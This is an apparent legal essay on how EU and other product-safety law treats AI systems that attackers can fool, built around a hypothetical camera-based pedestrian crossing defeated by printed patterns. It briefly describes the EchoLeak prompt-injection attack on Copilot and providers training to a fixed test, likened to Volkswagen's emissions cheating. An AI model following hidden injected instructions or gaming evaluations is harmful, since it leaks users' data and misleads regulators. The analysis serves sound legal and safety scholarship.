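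The Supreme Court gave technology-forcing its name in *Union Electric v EPA* (1976). An electricity company in St Louis argued that it could not meet Missouri's sulphur dioxide limits, for technical and economic reasons. The judges held unanimously that the EPA could not reject a state's clean-air plan on that ground. Congress had given the requirements a "technology-forcing character" so that companies would develop equipment that seemed infeasible at the time. The company could still ask Missouri for a variance and raise the same objections when the EPA negotiated a compliance order. Justice Lewis Powell, who agreed with the result, doubted that Congress would have wanted to cut off a city's electricity.

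Forcing worked for cars under fairly favourable conditions. Everyone measured emissions in grams per mile with the same official test. Chemical companies already made catalysts for other purposes and stood to earn a lot by adapting them. The government made petrol stations sell unleaded fuel, without which the converters would have failed. Deadline extensions let regulators keep up the pressure without relying on a threat to close factories, which nobody would have believed for long.

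In 1990, California required 2% of large carmakers' new cars to be emission-free by 1998. It dropped the early targets in 1996 because batteries were not good enough.

Resistance to attacks meets some of these conditions. A legislator could require that attacks succeed less than 1% of the time in a named test from, say, 2032, and allow extensions. Although the models themselves have no equivalent of the catalyst, the direction of development is also clear for some systems that use them. A crossing could combine its camera with radar, which a printed pattern does not fool, and developers can restrict what an agent may do.

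The bigger difference between an AI system and a catalytic converter is that the AI system faces attackers who study it. Companies can also cheat on a fixed test. In 2015, American authorities announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise the official exhaust test and clean their emissions only during it. Even without intending to deceive anyone, an AI provider could train its system on the attacks in the official test and leave it vulnerable to others. The test would therefore have to include new attacks every year, which would make the target less predictable for the companies that are supposed to invest in reaching it.

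Article 15 does not force providers to develop new technology in this way. It sets no future level of resilience and no deadline for reaching one, and a duty to be as resilient as *possible* gives providers little reason to spend money on resilience that is not yet possible.

### Impossibility as a defence

The EU Court treats the maxim that nobody is bound to do the impossible as a general principle of EU law, but it rarely excuses anyone completely. In a case brought by a Montessori school in Rome (C-622/16 P, 2018), Italy had exempted church-run and other non-commercial bodies from property tax. The Commission found that this was unlawful state aid but did not order Italy to recover the money, because Italian tax databases could not show which buildings had qualified. The Court accepted the principle but annulled the decision not to order recovery, because the Commission had not checked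 whether Italy could get the information some other way or recover at least part of the aid.

By that reasoning, a provider cannot just show that one defence failed. It would have to look at the alternatives and do what is possible. If no software can recognise every printed pattern, the provider may still be able to change the camera, add radar or limit where the city installs the system.

Criminal involvement does not by itself excuse a failure to meet the goal. When the Commission sued Italy over the rubbish piling up in Campania (C-297/08, 2010), the government pointed to organised crime in the waste business, among other things. The EU Court held that criminal activity, even if proven, did not excuse the breach. A state or company can plead *force majeure* only for abnormal and unforeseeable events whose consequences it could not have avoided with all due care, which rules out an attack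 that researchers have described in print, because such an attack is foreseeable.

The defence faces a deeper difficulty in product law, because the provider of the crossing has no duty to sell it. If the law forbids the sale of crossings that miss more than 1% of pedestrians, the provider can obey by not selling any. The maxim helps someone who has to act and cannot, such as a city that must treat its sewage, as in the Whitburn case.

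A provider can argue that a requirement nobody can meet amounts to a ban, and that the AI Act lists its bans in Article 5. This is a good argument against reading Article 15 as a duty of result, but it is much weaker when an authority acts against one particular system. If an authority stops the system at one crossing because 8% is too dangerous, that decision doesn't ban AI from traffic lights in general.

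If no known design reaches the goal, that may affect whether a provider is fined more than whether it can sell its system. Under Article 99(7) of the AI Act, authorities setting a fine must consider whether the provider acted intentionally or negligently. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), a case on data protection law, the EU Court held that authorities may impose a fine only for intentional or negligent breaches. If the Court takes the same view of the AI Act, a provider that did everything possible, and had good reason to think this was enough, could escape the fine but still have to withdraw the system. A provider could not escape the fine if it knew its system fell short and sold it anyway.

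### When the remaining risk is acceptable

Under Article 9(5) of the AI Act, the residual risk of each hazard, and the overall residual risk of the system, must be "judged to be acceptable". This test is separate from the one in Article 15, so a system can be as resilient as possible and still be too dangerous to sell. In that respect, the AI Act is closer to *Kalkar* than to machinery law.

The two parts of the test can give different results. Suppose an authority accepts at most 0.5 injuries a year from any single hazard and 1 from the whole crossing. In the earlier example of ten dangerous attempts a year, defence A leaves 0.8 injuries, which exceeds the limit for a single hazard, while defence B leaves 0.5 and meets it. If fog causes another 0.4 injuries a year and power cuts 0.3, then with defence B every hazard is acceptable by itself, but the total of 1.2 is too high. The provider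 can reduce the total with a better backup battery, which is much easier than outwitting attackers. A better battery would not make defence A acceptable, because the injuries from attacks would still exceed the limit for a single hazard.

The AI Act contains no such limits, but EU railway law does. Its common safety method lets companies show that a risk is acceptable by following recognised codes of practice, comparing the system with a similar one already in use, or estimating the risk explicitly. When a technical failure could kill at least one person but would typically affect very few people, the company need not reduce the risk further if the failure occurs at most once in ten million operating hours. A crossing runs for 8,760 hours a year, so 0.8 injuries a year is about one every 11,000 hours, roughly 900 times the railway limit. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because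 the railway limit concerns potentially fatal failures and was not written for sabotage, but the gap is too wide for a small adjustment to close.

This provider would fare better if its crossing were compared with a similar system. If the city's old push-button signals led to two injuries a year because people got tired of waiting, a new crossing with 1.2 injuries a year might be acceptable, even though an attacker can fool it, unlike the old signals. Whether it is acceptable would then depend on the number of attacks.

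A court should reject a literal reading of Article 9(3), which limits Article 9 to risks that a provider can reasonably reduce. That reading would exclude any weakness that nobody can repair, so the dangers that are hardest to fix would need no judgement of acceptability. Providers can reduce the danger from almost any weakness, even one they cannot repair, by giving the system less to do. For example, a bank that cannot stop prompt injection can still make a clerk approve every loan, so the provider can reasonably reduce the risk.

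Even a provider that wins this argument may have to change its system. Under Article 82, if a national authority finds that a high-risk system complies with the whole Act but still endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must require measures that remove the danger. Complying with Article 15 therefore does not guarantee that a provider can keep selling its system, whichever meaning of "possible" the courts adopt.

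### Products without known exploitable vulnerabilities

The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general law on the cybersecurity of connected products, has a requirement that looks harder for AI to meet than anything in Article 15. Annex I of the Act (*Regulation (EU) 2024/2847*, 2024) requires manufacturers to make products available "without known exploitable vulnerabilities", where applicable and on the basis of a risk assessment. The rule takes effect on 11 December 2027, nine days after Article 15 begins to apply to Annex III systems.

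The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) quote the definitions. A vulnerability is a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. It is exploitable if an adversary could use it effectively "under practical operational conditions". Applied literally to the crossing, the rule works like this:

1. The camera's susceptibility to printed patterns is a weakness that an attacker can exploit.
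2. The pattern works on a real street, so the vulnerability is exploitable.
3. The provider has measured the 8% success rate itself, so the vulnerability is known.
4. The provider may not sell the crossing.

The same steps would exclude almost every AI agent that reads outside material. The AI Act makes the third step hard to deny because the provider must publish the tested level of robustness in its instructions for use.

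The Commission's explanations soften the rule without removing it. According to the FAQs, manufacturers do not have to keep products free of all vulnerabilities. A phone whose password check fails only if someone opens the case and fires a laser at the chip may have no *exploitable* vulnerability. Whether a vulnerability is exploitable depends on other controls that limit the attack and on how much access the attacker needs, which is very little when the attack is a sheet of paper taped to a lamp post.

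The European Commission's draft *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (March 2026) explains that a vulnerability counts as known if a prominent public database lists it, if reliable media have reported it prominently, or if the manufacturer has learned of it from a researcher or its own tests. The manufacturer has a limited time to check whether a report is true and applies to its product. The draft also describes the rule as risk-based, meaning that the manufacturer decides whether it can securely sell the product based on how severe and exploitable the vulnerability is and what harm it could do.

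Databases already list weaknesses of this kind. In 2025 researchers disclosed EchoLeak, an attack in which hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak a company's data. The flaw received an entry in the CVE list, the main public register of software vulnerabilities, and Microsoft fixed it. But an entry like this covers only one attack on one product, and no one can fix the general tendency of language models to follow hidden instructions in the same way.

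A court could build on this difference by treating a particular attack that works against a product as a known vulnerability, and the general susceptibility of the technology as a risk for the manufacturer to manage. If someone has published a printable pattern that defeats the crossing, the provider would have to deal with that pattern before selling, but would not have to prove that no other pattern exists. This reading makes the rule workable, but it has no firm basis in the definition, which includes any "susceptibility". It also rewards providers for blocking individual patterns, which attackers can replace within hours.

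Changing the product around the model is a safer way to comply. The draft guidance suggests reducing the attack surface, adding safeguards, limiting functions or defining the intended purpose more precisely. If radar keeps the light red whenever it detects someone at the kerb, an attacker can still fool the camera but gains nothing. The provider then has a good argument that the crossing as a whole has no exploitable vulnerability. The machinery rules lead to a similar solution.

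Under the Commission's draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer's risk tolerance, commercial strategy and costs are not grounds for deciding whether a product meets the requirements. The Commission published the final guidance in July 2026, and Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that it takes the same position. If the available measures cannot deal with a risk adequately, the manufacturer may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose. The guidance is not binding, and the draft expressly confined it to the Cyber Resilience Act. But the AI Act leaves the role of cost unsettled, and an authority may well look to the Cyber Resilience Act to settle it.

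### How the Cyber Resilience Act connects to Article 15

Under Article 12 of the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, a high-risk AI system that is also a product covered by that Act counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act on three conditions. The product must fulfil the security requirements in Part I of Annex I to the Cyber Resilience Act, the manufacturer's procedures for handling vulnerabilities must comply with Part II of that annex, and the EU declaration of conformity must demonstrate the level of protection that Article 15 requires.

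The last condition makes the link partly circular, because the provider has to know what level Article 15 requires before it can show that the level has been reached. A lenient court could treat the condition as a formality once the provider meets the other two. A stricter one would ask for separate evidence on adversarial examples and data poisoning, which ordinary software security hardly covers. Recital 51 supports the stricter view, since under it manufacturers should include such attacks in their risk assessment. According to Orrick, the Commission has only indicated that later guidance may deal with the overlap between the two laws.

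Many AI systems will not benefit from Article 12 because, as Orrick explains, software that runs remotely, without the customer installing anything, usually falls outside the Cyber Resilience Act. A recruitment service that employers open in a browser would normally have to satisfy Article 15 directly. The crossing, with its camera and connected controller, is a product under both laws.

Even for the crossing, Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act covers only cybersecurity. The provider's declaration under that Act therefore creates no presumption of compliance with Article 15(4) of the AI Act, which covers accidental errors such as those caused by the shop's poster.

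## Compensation after an attack

Suppose someone puts up the printed pattern, which makes a car's camera miss a pedestrian, and the car hits her. She may never find out who put up the pattern, so she sues the provider. Since 1985, EU law has made producers liable for damage from defective products even if they did nothing wrong. Under the Product Liability Directive of that year, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect. That test does not contain the word "possible", and judges have disagreed about whether a producer can defend itself by arguing that nobody could have made the product safer.

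### Infected blood

In *A and Others v National Blood Authority and Others* (High Court of Justice, 2001), 114 people sued because blood transfusions had infected them with hepatitis C. About one bag of blood in a hundred carried the virus. Doctors knew this but rarely told their patients. No specific test existed when the earliest claimants were infected, and British blood centres did not screen donations for the virus until September 1991. The authorities argued that the public could not expect a level of safety that was unattainable.

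Mr Justice Burton rejected this argument. He held that patients expect clean blood, and that carrying out every reasonable test does not meet that expectation. He therefore refused to consider whether the infection was avoidable, or what it would have cost to avoid it. Lawmakers had wanted to spare victims from proving fault, and an inquiry into possible precautions would reintroduce that question. After about twenty days of such evidence, he remarked that it "looks like fault, and it quacks like fault". The 1985 directive also contains a narrow defence for dangers that nobody could have discovered. If producers could also escape liability for known but unavoidable dangers, their defence would be much wider than the one in the text.

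A producer that knows of a risk and keeps supplying the product therefore does so at its own risk, and can insure against it. This is easier to justify for an AI provider, which can stop selling, than for a blood service, which has to supply hospitals. According to Hansard's *HL Deb 23 April 2001 vol 625 c24WA* (2001), the government would have liked some points clarified but did not appeal because it did not want to prolong the claimants' uncertainty.

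Burton called the infected bags non-standard products because they differed from what the producer intended. Every copy of the crossing's software has the same weakness, so the crossing is a standard product. Burton thought avoidability irrelevant for standard products too, but he would let a court compare the product with others on the market and consider its price.

He also accepted that a known risk may not be a defect if the public knows about it and accepts it. That hardly helps the provider of the crossing. The AI Act requires the provider to state the level of robustness in the instructions for use, but these go to the city, so pedestrians would know as little about the 8% as the patients knew about the risk from the blood.

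### Two disputes over artificial hips

Fifteen years later, another judge of the High Court of Justice took a different view in *Wilkes v DePuy International Limited* (2016). The steel shaft of a man's artificial hip had broken three years after his operation. Mr Justice Hickinbottom held that safety is always relative, because no effective medical product is free of risk. A court may therefore consider a product's benefits, how easily the producer could have reduced the risk, and even the cost. He borrowed an example from a textbook. A car would be safer with bulletproof glass, but nobody would call an ordinary car defective for lacking it.

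In rejecting the claim, Hickinbottom also gave weight to technical standards. The manufacturer had tested similar shafts under a load about 40% above what the British standard required, and run some of the tests for twice the required number of cycles. Compliance with standards is not a complete defence, but it can be strong evidence that a product is safe enough.

Mrs Justice Andrews largely followed Burton in *Gee v DePuy* (2018), a case about metal-on-metal artificial hips. She thought he had reached the right result for blood but should not have made it a general rule to exclude avoidability and benefit. She used the manufacturer's lawyer's example of a new chemotherapy drug that works better than its rivals but has a rare and serious side effect. A court that looked only at the side effect could not sensibly decide how much safety patients may expect.

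She added that, in a suitable case, the public might not be entitled to expect something "scientifically impossible or prohibitively expensive". AI providers will want to quote this, but she did not make impossibility a defence in its own right. A drug that unpredictably caused brain damage would almost certainly be defective, even if the manufacturer could have done nothing about it.

All artificial hips wear out, so Andrews held in *Gee* that a tendency to shed metal particles was not in itself a defect. The patients had to show that their hips were materially more likely to fail within ten years than comparable ones. They lost because Andrews could not conclude that this was so, according to Mondaq's *England Wales High Court judgment in metal on metal hip group litigation*.

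An AI provider could similarly argue that some weakness is normal because attackers can fool every camera. The result depends on which comparison the court chooses. A miss rate of 8% is normal among crossings with defence A but poor compared with crossings that have defence B. No printed pattern can fool an old push-button signal, so any miss rate above zero is abnormal by that comparison. The patients in *Gee* compared metal-on-metal hips with established hips made of other materials, and the manufacturer accepted that they could make this comparison. A pedestrian could likewise compare the AI system with the older signals, though the provider could point to injuries that those signals cause for other reasons.

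*One Step Forward and Two Steps Back in Product Liability* (2017), a comment on *Wilkes*, criticises the judgment for giving little guidance on when a product is defective. The criticism is fair, because a provider cannot work out in advance how robust its system has to be if every circumstance may count and none has a fixed weight. These English judgments do not bind EU courts, but all three judges were interpreting a law based on the 1985 directive, so lawyers elsewhere can use their arguments.

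### Airbags that opened without a crash

German courts take avoidability into account but examine it in a fixed order. The leading case is the Bundesgerichtshof's *Zur Haftung eines Fahrzeugherstellers für die Fehlauslösung von Airbags* (2009), a judgment of Germany's highest civil court. A driver claimed that the side airbags of his BMW had gone off when he hit a pothole or swerved onto the verge, injuring an artery in his neck and causing a stroke. The lower court had dismissed his claim because preventing such misfires went beyond the state of the art. The Bundesgerichtshof sent the case back and explained how to assess a design:

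1. The court identifies the measures that the latest science and technology make possible. It must not rely on what is usual in the industry, because a whole industry can lag behind.
2. A safer design counts only if it is ready for series production. The manufacturer does not have to use ideas that exist on the drawing board or are still in testing.
3. The court asks whether the measure is reasonable, given the size of the danger, the production costs, the effect on sales, and the ratio of cost to benefit. A danger to life justifies more expense than a danger to property.
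4. If nobody can yet avoid the danger, the court weighs its severity and likelihood against the product's benefits and decides whether the manufacturer may sell the product at all.
5. If the manufacturer may sell it, it must normally warn users about dangers that they would not know of.

Spitzer (2010), in *Haftung des Autoherstellers für eine „brandgefährliche“ Standheizung*, reports the same wording of the first step in an Austrian case about a car heater that was a fire hazard. The fourth step resembles *Kalkar*, except that a civil court applies it after someone has been hurt.

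The judges summed up the carmaker's duty as removing the risk of misfires as far as is technically possible ("technisch möglich") and economically reasonable ("wirtschaftlich zumutbar"). The judgment has a separate term for cost, but the German text of Article 15(4) has only "möglich", so a German lawyer could cite the judgment to argue that the AI Act does not limit the duty by cost.

BMW had already recalled earlier models over the fault in 1999, in Mexico and the United States, and changed their airbag software. The driver's car had a newer version of the software, which BMW believed had solved the problem. The court held that a manufacturer is not excused by wrongly believing that it has removed a known danger. An AI provider is in much the same position if it trains its model on a published attack pattern and finds that the pattern no longer works, but a slightly different one succeeds.

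### A weakness shared by a whole series

People injured by a product must normally prove that it was defective. The EU Court relaxed this rule in *Boston Scientific* (C-503/13, 2015), a case about pacemakers and implanted defibrillators. Some devices in the series had a fault that could be fatal, and doctors could not tell which ones without removing them. One of the products was 17 to 20 times more likely to fail than normal. Patients had their devices replaced, and German health insurers claimed the costs from the manufacturer.

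The EU Court held that if products in a series have a potential defect, a national court may treat all of them as defective without proof that a particular one has the defect. Sanchez-Graells, in *Don't skip a beat*, considers this reasoning very significant. The reasoning rests on the "abnormal potential for damage" of devices that keep people alive, so it would not cover every weakness in every product. Andrews stressed this limit in *Gee*.

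If one copy of the software has a weakness, it is easy to show that the whole series has it, because all crossings with the same version share the weakness. The claimant's difficulty is to show that the weakness is abnormal. Under the ruling, the manufacturer owes the cost of an operation only if the operation is necessary to overcome the defect. In 2017 the American authorities announced a software update for about 465,000 pacemakers that attackers could have reprogrammed by radio. Patients who could have had the update would find it hard to claim for a new pacemaker.

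### The 2024 Product Liability Directive

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* replaces the 1985 directive for products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026. (The original text said "after 9 December", but a correction in May 2026 included that day.) Member states have until the same date to write the directive into national law. If a state is late, an injured person cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company, but national courts must still interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can. With a few exceptions, states may not offer more or less protection than the directive does.

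The new directive expressly treats software as a product, including software that customers use over the internet. A recruitment service that runs in a browser is therefore covered, even though it usually falls outside the Cyber Resilience Act. Under recital 13, which DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) summarises, the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity.

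A product is now defective if it falls short either of the safety that people may expect or of the safety that EU or national law demands. Article 7 also adds to the circumstances that a court must consider. Four of them matter for attacks:

- the product's compliance with safety requirements, including those on cybersecurity that affect safety
- its ability to keep learning after it is sold
- the reasonably foreseeable effect of other products connected to it
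- its failure to prevent damage, if preventing damage is its very purpose

The last of these was written for products such as smoke alarms, according to the recitals in the Council of the EU's text. A pedestrian would say that it applies to a system that holds cars back while someone is crossing. The provider could reply that the system also exists to let cars through.

Under another recital, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. The provider could therefore still be liable even if it stated the 8% in the instructions for use and the city read them.

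The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination. If someone manipulates a recruitment system and a better candidate is rejected as a result, that candidate needs another legal basis for a claim, such as national discrimination law. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025.

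### How Article 15 can decide a claim

Under Article 7(3), a product is not defective solely because a better one is already on the market. The 1985 directive protected producers only against comparison with later products. The provider of the crossing can now argue that the existence of defence B does not by itself prove that its product was defective.

Under Article 10(2)(b), however, a court must presume that a product is defective if the claimant shows that it breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the damage in question. Article 15 of the AI Act is mandatory for high-risk systems, and one of its aims is to protect people's safety. The pedestrian's argument would run as follows:

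1. Article 15 required the crossing to be more resilient than it was.
2. The requirement is meant to prevent injuries like hers.
3. The court must therefore presume that the crossing was defective.
4. Her injury is typical of that defect, so the court must also presume that the defect caused it.

The first step depends on what "possible" means. If it means technically feasible at any price, defence A fell short of Article 15 because B was on sale, and the presumption applies. If cost also matters, A was probably enough for a crossing with ten dangerous attempts a year. The pedestrian then has no presumption from Article 15, and Article 7(3) stops her from relying only on the fact that B existed.

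The provider may try to rebut the presumption, but it is not obvious how. A product is also defective if it lacks the safety that EU law requires, so a proven breach of Article 15 comes close to proving the defect. Rebuttal is more plausible if the breach has little to do with the product's safety, for example if the provider tested the crossing properly but documented the tests badly.

A claimant cannot use this route until Article 15 applies. A crossing sold in the summer of 2027 falls under the new directive but not yet under Article 15, so the court would have to decide what safety people may expect without relying on that article. From 11 December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act may offer an easier route. If the court found that the provider had sold the crossing with a known exploitable vulnerability, the pedestrian could base the presumption on that breach and would not have to argue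 about what "possible" means.

A provider that complies with Article 15 can still face claims. People may be entitled to expect more than the law requires. Compliance is a defence under the directive only if it caused the defect, and Article 15 does not force a provider to make its crossing easy to fool. Compliance would still be useful evidence, as it was in *Wilkes*.

Claimants who cannot prove a breach can ask the court to order the provider to disclose relevant evidence. The court must do so if the claim is plausible, and must presume a defect if the provider refuses. It must also presume a defect if one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. These rules could matter a great deal for AI because outsiders can rarely test a provider's model under realistic conditions.

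### Dangers that nobody could have discovered

The directive keeps the development-risk defence, which Burton had called very restricted. A producer escapes liability if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The EU Court interpreted the same words in *Commission v United Kingdom* (C-300/95, 1997), which is separate from the later case about workplaces. According to the summary in *Gee*, the relevant knowledge includes the most advanced, even if the industry does not usually have it, but it must have been accessible at the time. The Advocate General's example of inaccessible knowledge was the work of a researcher in Manchuria who publishes only in Chinese in a local journal. If anyone can download a paper on attacks, it is plainly accessible, even if nobody at the company has read it.

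The defence covers only dangers that nobody could discover, so it does not help a producer that knew of a danger but could not remove it. Most of the attacks in Article 15(5) are known dangers of this kind.

A provider might argue that the attack pattern was new. Both Burton and the Bundesgerichtshof rejected that kind of argument. The blood service could not tell which bags were infected, but it knew that some were. In the airbag case, the German judges asked whether anyone could have recognised the general risk of the chosen design, not the exact fault. Researchers have known since 2013 that small, deliberate changes to an image can mislead neural networks, and prompt injection has been public knowledge since 2022. A new pattern or wording is therefore another instance of a known danger, and the defence is realistic only for a new kind of attack. If somebody discovered that a certain flicker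 in street lamps makes cameras fail to detect people, and no earlier research had suggested this, the first victim might get no compensation from the provider.

Even then, the defence might not last long. Under the new directive, it depends on what was discoverable when the product was sold "or" while the manufacturer controlled it, and that control lasts as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. A court is unlikely to accept a provider's argument that the "or" lets it choose the more convenient date, because the same article makes manufacturers liable for a lack of updates "necessary to maintain safety". If the flicker attack became known in March and the provider did nothing, a person injured in October would have a good claim.

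An update that merely improves the product does not show that the old version was defective, but such an update is hard to distinguish from one that maintains safety. If a new attack raises the crossing's miss rate from 8% to 18%, an update that brings it back to 8% maintains safety. An update that lowers the rate from 8% to 5% looks like an improvement, unless 8% was too high from the start.

Member states may keep existing rules that exclude the development-risk defence altogether. Finland and Luxembourg had such rules when Burton decided the blood case. States may also introduce new exclusions for specific types of product, if the public interest justifies them.

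### When a third party carried out the attack

The provider will say that the vandal caused the accident. Under Article 13 of the directive, the vandal's act does not reduce the provider's liability if a defect in the product also contributed to the damage. A recital gives the example of a third party who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability. The provider can try to recover the money from the vandal if he is found. Its liability may fall if the pedestrian was herself at fault, for instance by running into the road without looking. A contract with the city that limits the provider's liability has no effect on her claim.

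Article 13 only helps a claimant if the product was defective. A traffic light is not defective just because someone can saw through its cable, since nobody is entitled to expect a light to withstand every form of sabotage. An attack with a sheet of paper differs from one with a saw only in degree. The easier and more foreseeable an attack is, the more protection people may expect.

If the weakness lies in a model that the provider bought from another company, that company can also be liable, as the manufacturer of a defective component. The pedestrian can claim the full amount from either.

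### Alternative designs and thieves in American law

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law. Courts often follow the Restatements, summaries of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body. Under the Restatement (Third) of 1998, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without it. The claimant normally has to present the alternative, and courts compare its cost and drawbacks with the harm it would prevent. This test is close to the even balance of cost and harm. Not every state follows the test. In California, once a claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

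Under comment k to section 402A of the older Restatement (Second), a product that is "quite incapable of being made safe" for its ordinary use is not defective if the producer makes it properly and gives adequate warnings. The comment's main example is the early rabies vaccine, which could have severe side effects but protected people from certain death.

Language models that follow hidden instructions seem to fit this description, but courts have mostly confined comment k to drugs, vaccines and medical devices. Also, unlike a patient or doctor who chooses a vaccine, a pedestrian did not choose the crossing's software and receives no warning.

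In *Bruesewitz v Wyeth* (2011), the Supreme Court had to decide what "unavoidable" means in a vaccine-injury law whose wording comes from comment k. Justice Scalia, for the majority, took the vaccine's design as given, because any side effect could be avoided by designing a different vaccine. Justice Sotomayor, dissenting, thought a side effect is unavoidable only if no feasible alternative design would have prevented it. An AI provider could exploit the same ambiguity. A system designed with a single camera may be unable to do better than 8%, while one with radar might do so easily.

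American courts have also considered products that failed to resist criminals. In *Elsroth v Johnson & Johnson* (1988), a woman died from a painkiller capsule that someone had filled with cyanide. The package had three seals. A federal court in New York accepted that no packaging can defeat every determined tamperer. It dismissed the claim because the manufacturer owed its customers reasonable resistance to tampering and had provided it.

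The Kia and Hyundai litigation went worse for the producers. Many of their cars sold in the United States from 2011 to 2022 had no immobiliser, a device that stops the engine from starting without the right key. In 2022, social media videos showed how to start these cars with a USB plug, and thefts rose sharply. Insurance researchers found that immobilisers were standard in 26% of the two companies' 2015 models and in 96% of other manufacturers'. Several cities sued over the cost of the thefts and crashes. In 2023 a federal judge in California let their claims go ahead because thefts of such cars were foreseeable, even though thieves had done the immediate damage. The owners' class action settled without a trial on whether the design was defective.

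The two cases differ mainly in how the products compared with their rivals. The painkiller had as much protection as anyone could reasonably offer, while the cars lacked a cheap device that nearly all competitors had installed. Defence B falls between these cases because it is on sale but costs ten times as much as A.

People who sue before any attack has happened usually lose. In *Cahen v Toyota* (2017), a federal appeals court rejected the claims of drivers whose cars could be hacked, because nobody had hacked such a car outside a controlled test and so the risk was speculative. Patients whose pacemakers may be defective are better off under *Boston Scientific*, though the patients in that case had already had an operation.

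American judges have only begun to apply these rules to AI. In *Garcia v Character Technologies* (2025), a mother blamed a chatbot for her son's suicide. A federal judge in Florida treated the app as a product for her claims about its design and let those claims proceed. The case involved no attacker, and because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, the court never ruled on what a safer design would have been.

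### The crossing under each approach

The provider knew about the pattern and could have bought defence B, but chose A. The table assumes ten dangerous attempts a year. At that rate, B would prevent 0.3 injuries for an extra €9 million.

| Approach | Does it matter that B existed? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| *A v National Blood Authority* | only as a comparable product | defective, because pedestrians neither knew of the risk nor accepted it |
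| *Wilkes* and *Gee* | yes, together with its cost | open, and dependent on which crossings the court compares |
| German airbag judgment | yes, because it is ready for use | B probably too expensive, so the court must ask whether A was good enough to sell |
| 2024 directive, if Article 15 ignores cost | yes | presumed defective |
| 2024 directive, if Article 15 allows for cost | not by itself | no presumption from Article 15, but A may still be less safe than people may expect |
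| Reasonable alternative design | yes, if its cost is reasonable | probably not defective |

Defence C is still in testing, so it makes no difference in the German case. An American claimant would also struggle to show that it was a reasonable alternative design.

Even a pedestrian who proves a defect may have trouble with causation. Suppose the defect is that the crossing had A when it should have had B, and that everyone whom B misses would also have been missed by A. Of every eight people that A misses, B would have missed five anyway. The chance that B would have saved this particular pedestrian is therefore

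(8% − 5%) / 8% = 37.5%

An English claimant has to show that the defect more likely than not caused her injury, so on these figures alone she would lose. She would win only if A missed more than twice as many people as B. If the court instead describes the defect as the crossing's susceptibility to the pattern, causation is easy to show, because the camera would have detected her without that weakness. The new directive's presumption of causation helps her, but the provider may rebut it with the calculation above.

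Software can be tested in a way that gives better evidence than percentages. If the crossing stored the camera's pictures, an expert can run them through defence B and see whether it detects her. The same test is impossible for a broken hip implant, because nobody can repeat its years of use with a different implant.

Liability also affects which defence the provider installs. If it has to compensate every victim at €0.5 million per injury, it can expect to pay €1 million a year with no defence. With A, it would pay €0.4 million in compensation and €1 million for the defence; with B, it would pay €0.25 million in compensation and €10 million for the defence. A company that looked only at these sums would install nothing. It would install A only if it faced at least about 17 dangerous attempts a year. Strict liability therefore gives a company the same incentive as a test that weighs cost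 and harm equally. If lawmakers want pedestrians to have more protection than that, they need a safety rule that applies before an accident.

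## When possibility is judged and who must prove it

A safety rule that applies before an accident needs a date for judging what was possible. A defence that nobody could have built when the provider designed the crossing may be on sale when the city buys the crossing, and free to download a year later. A court has to decide which of those dates counts, and which side loses if the evidence doesn't show what was possible on that date.

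### Design, sale and daily use

Article 15 gives some support to judging possibility at any of three times. High-risk systems must be "designed and developed" to reach the required level, which points to the period when the provider chooses the cameras and trains the model. The provider must complete its conformity assessment before placing the system on the market, which points to the day of sale. Systems must also perform consistently "throughout their lifecycle", which points to every day of use.

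The design date suits providers best but is hard to defend, because a provider that finished its design in 2025 and sold the crossing in 2028 could ignore three years of published attacks. The day of sale fits EU product law better, because placing on the market generally refers to each individual product, not to a whole model range. If the provider sells a crossing to a second city in September, it must meet September's standard, even if an identical crossing passed in January.

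Whichever date a court chooses, it should judge by what people knew on that date, as the judges did in the foundry case *Adsett*. A blameless practice can become negligent once its danger is known. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), two patients lost their claim over spinal anaesthetics that had paralysed them in 1947, because nobody had recognised the danger before 1951. Lord Justice Denning added that a hospital that continued the practice after the warning could not complain if a court found it negligent.

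### What "throughout their lifecycle" adds

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* points out that the AI Act defines neither "consistently" nor "lifecycle". The Act also uses "lifetime", for example in its rule on keeping logs. That word may be a synonym for "lifecycle", or it may cover only the years of operation, while "lifecycle" covers everything from the first design to the system's retirement. Machine-learning researchers often measure consistency by how much a result varies over time. Consistency in this sense doesn't show that a system performs well enough, because a crossing that misses 18% of pedestrians every month is more consistent than one that improves from 18% to 8%.

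That leaves two ways to read the requirement. Under the first, the provider must maintain the level the system had on the day of sale. If the crossing missed 8% in January, it may not miss more than 8% later, even if attackers invent new methods. This reading makes Article 15 a duty of result against attacks that don't exist yet, and it also lets a provider stay at 8% after everyone else has reached 2%.

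Under a moving standard, the provider must reach whatever level is appropriate, or possible, at any given time. The provider does not breach Article 15 when a new attack appears that nobody can stop, but it can fall into breach when a new defence raises that level. Nolte and colleagues favour a moving standard because the Act makes risk management a continuous process and ties the requirements to the state of the art. Theirs is the better reading because the provider has to do only what is possible.

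Other articles also apply after the sale. Article 9 requires the provider to regularly review and update its risk management throughout the system's lifecycle. Article 72 requires it to collect and analyse data on the system's performance in use, so it can check whether the system still complies. If someone suffers serious harm, Article 73 gives the provider at most 15 days to report the incident, or 10 if the person died. Under Article 20, a provider with reason to think its system does not comply must immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall it.

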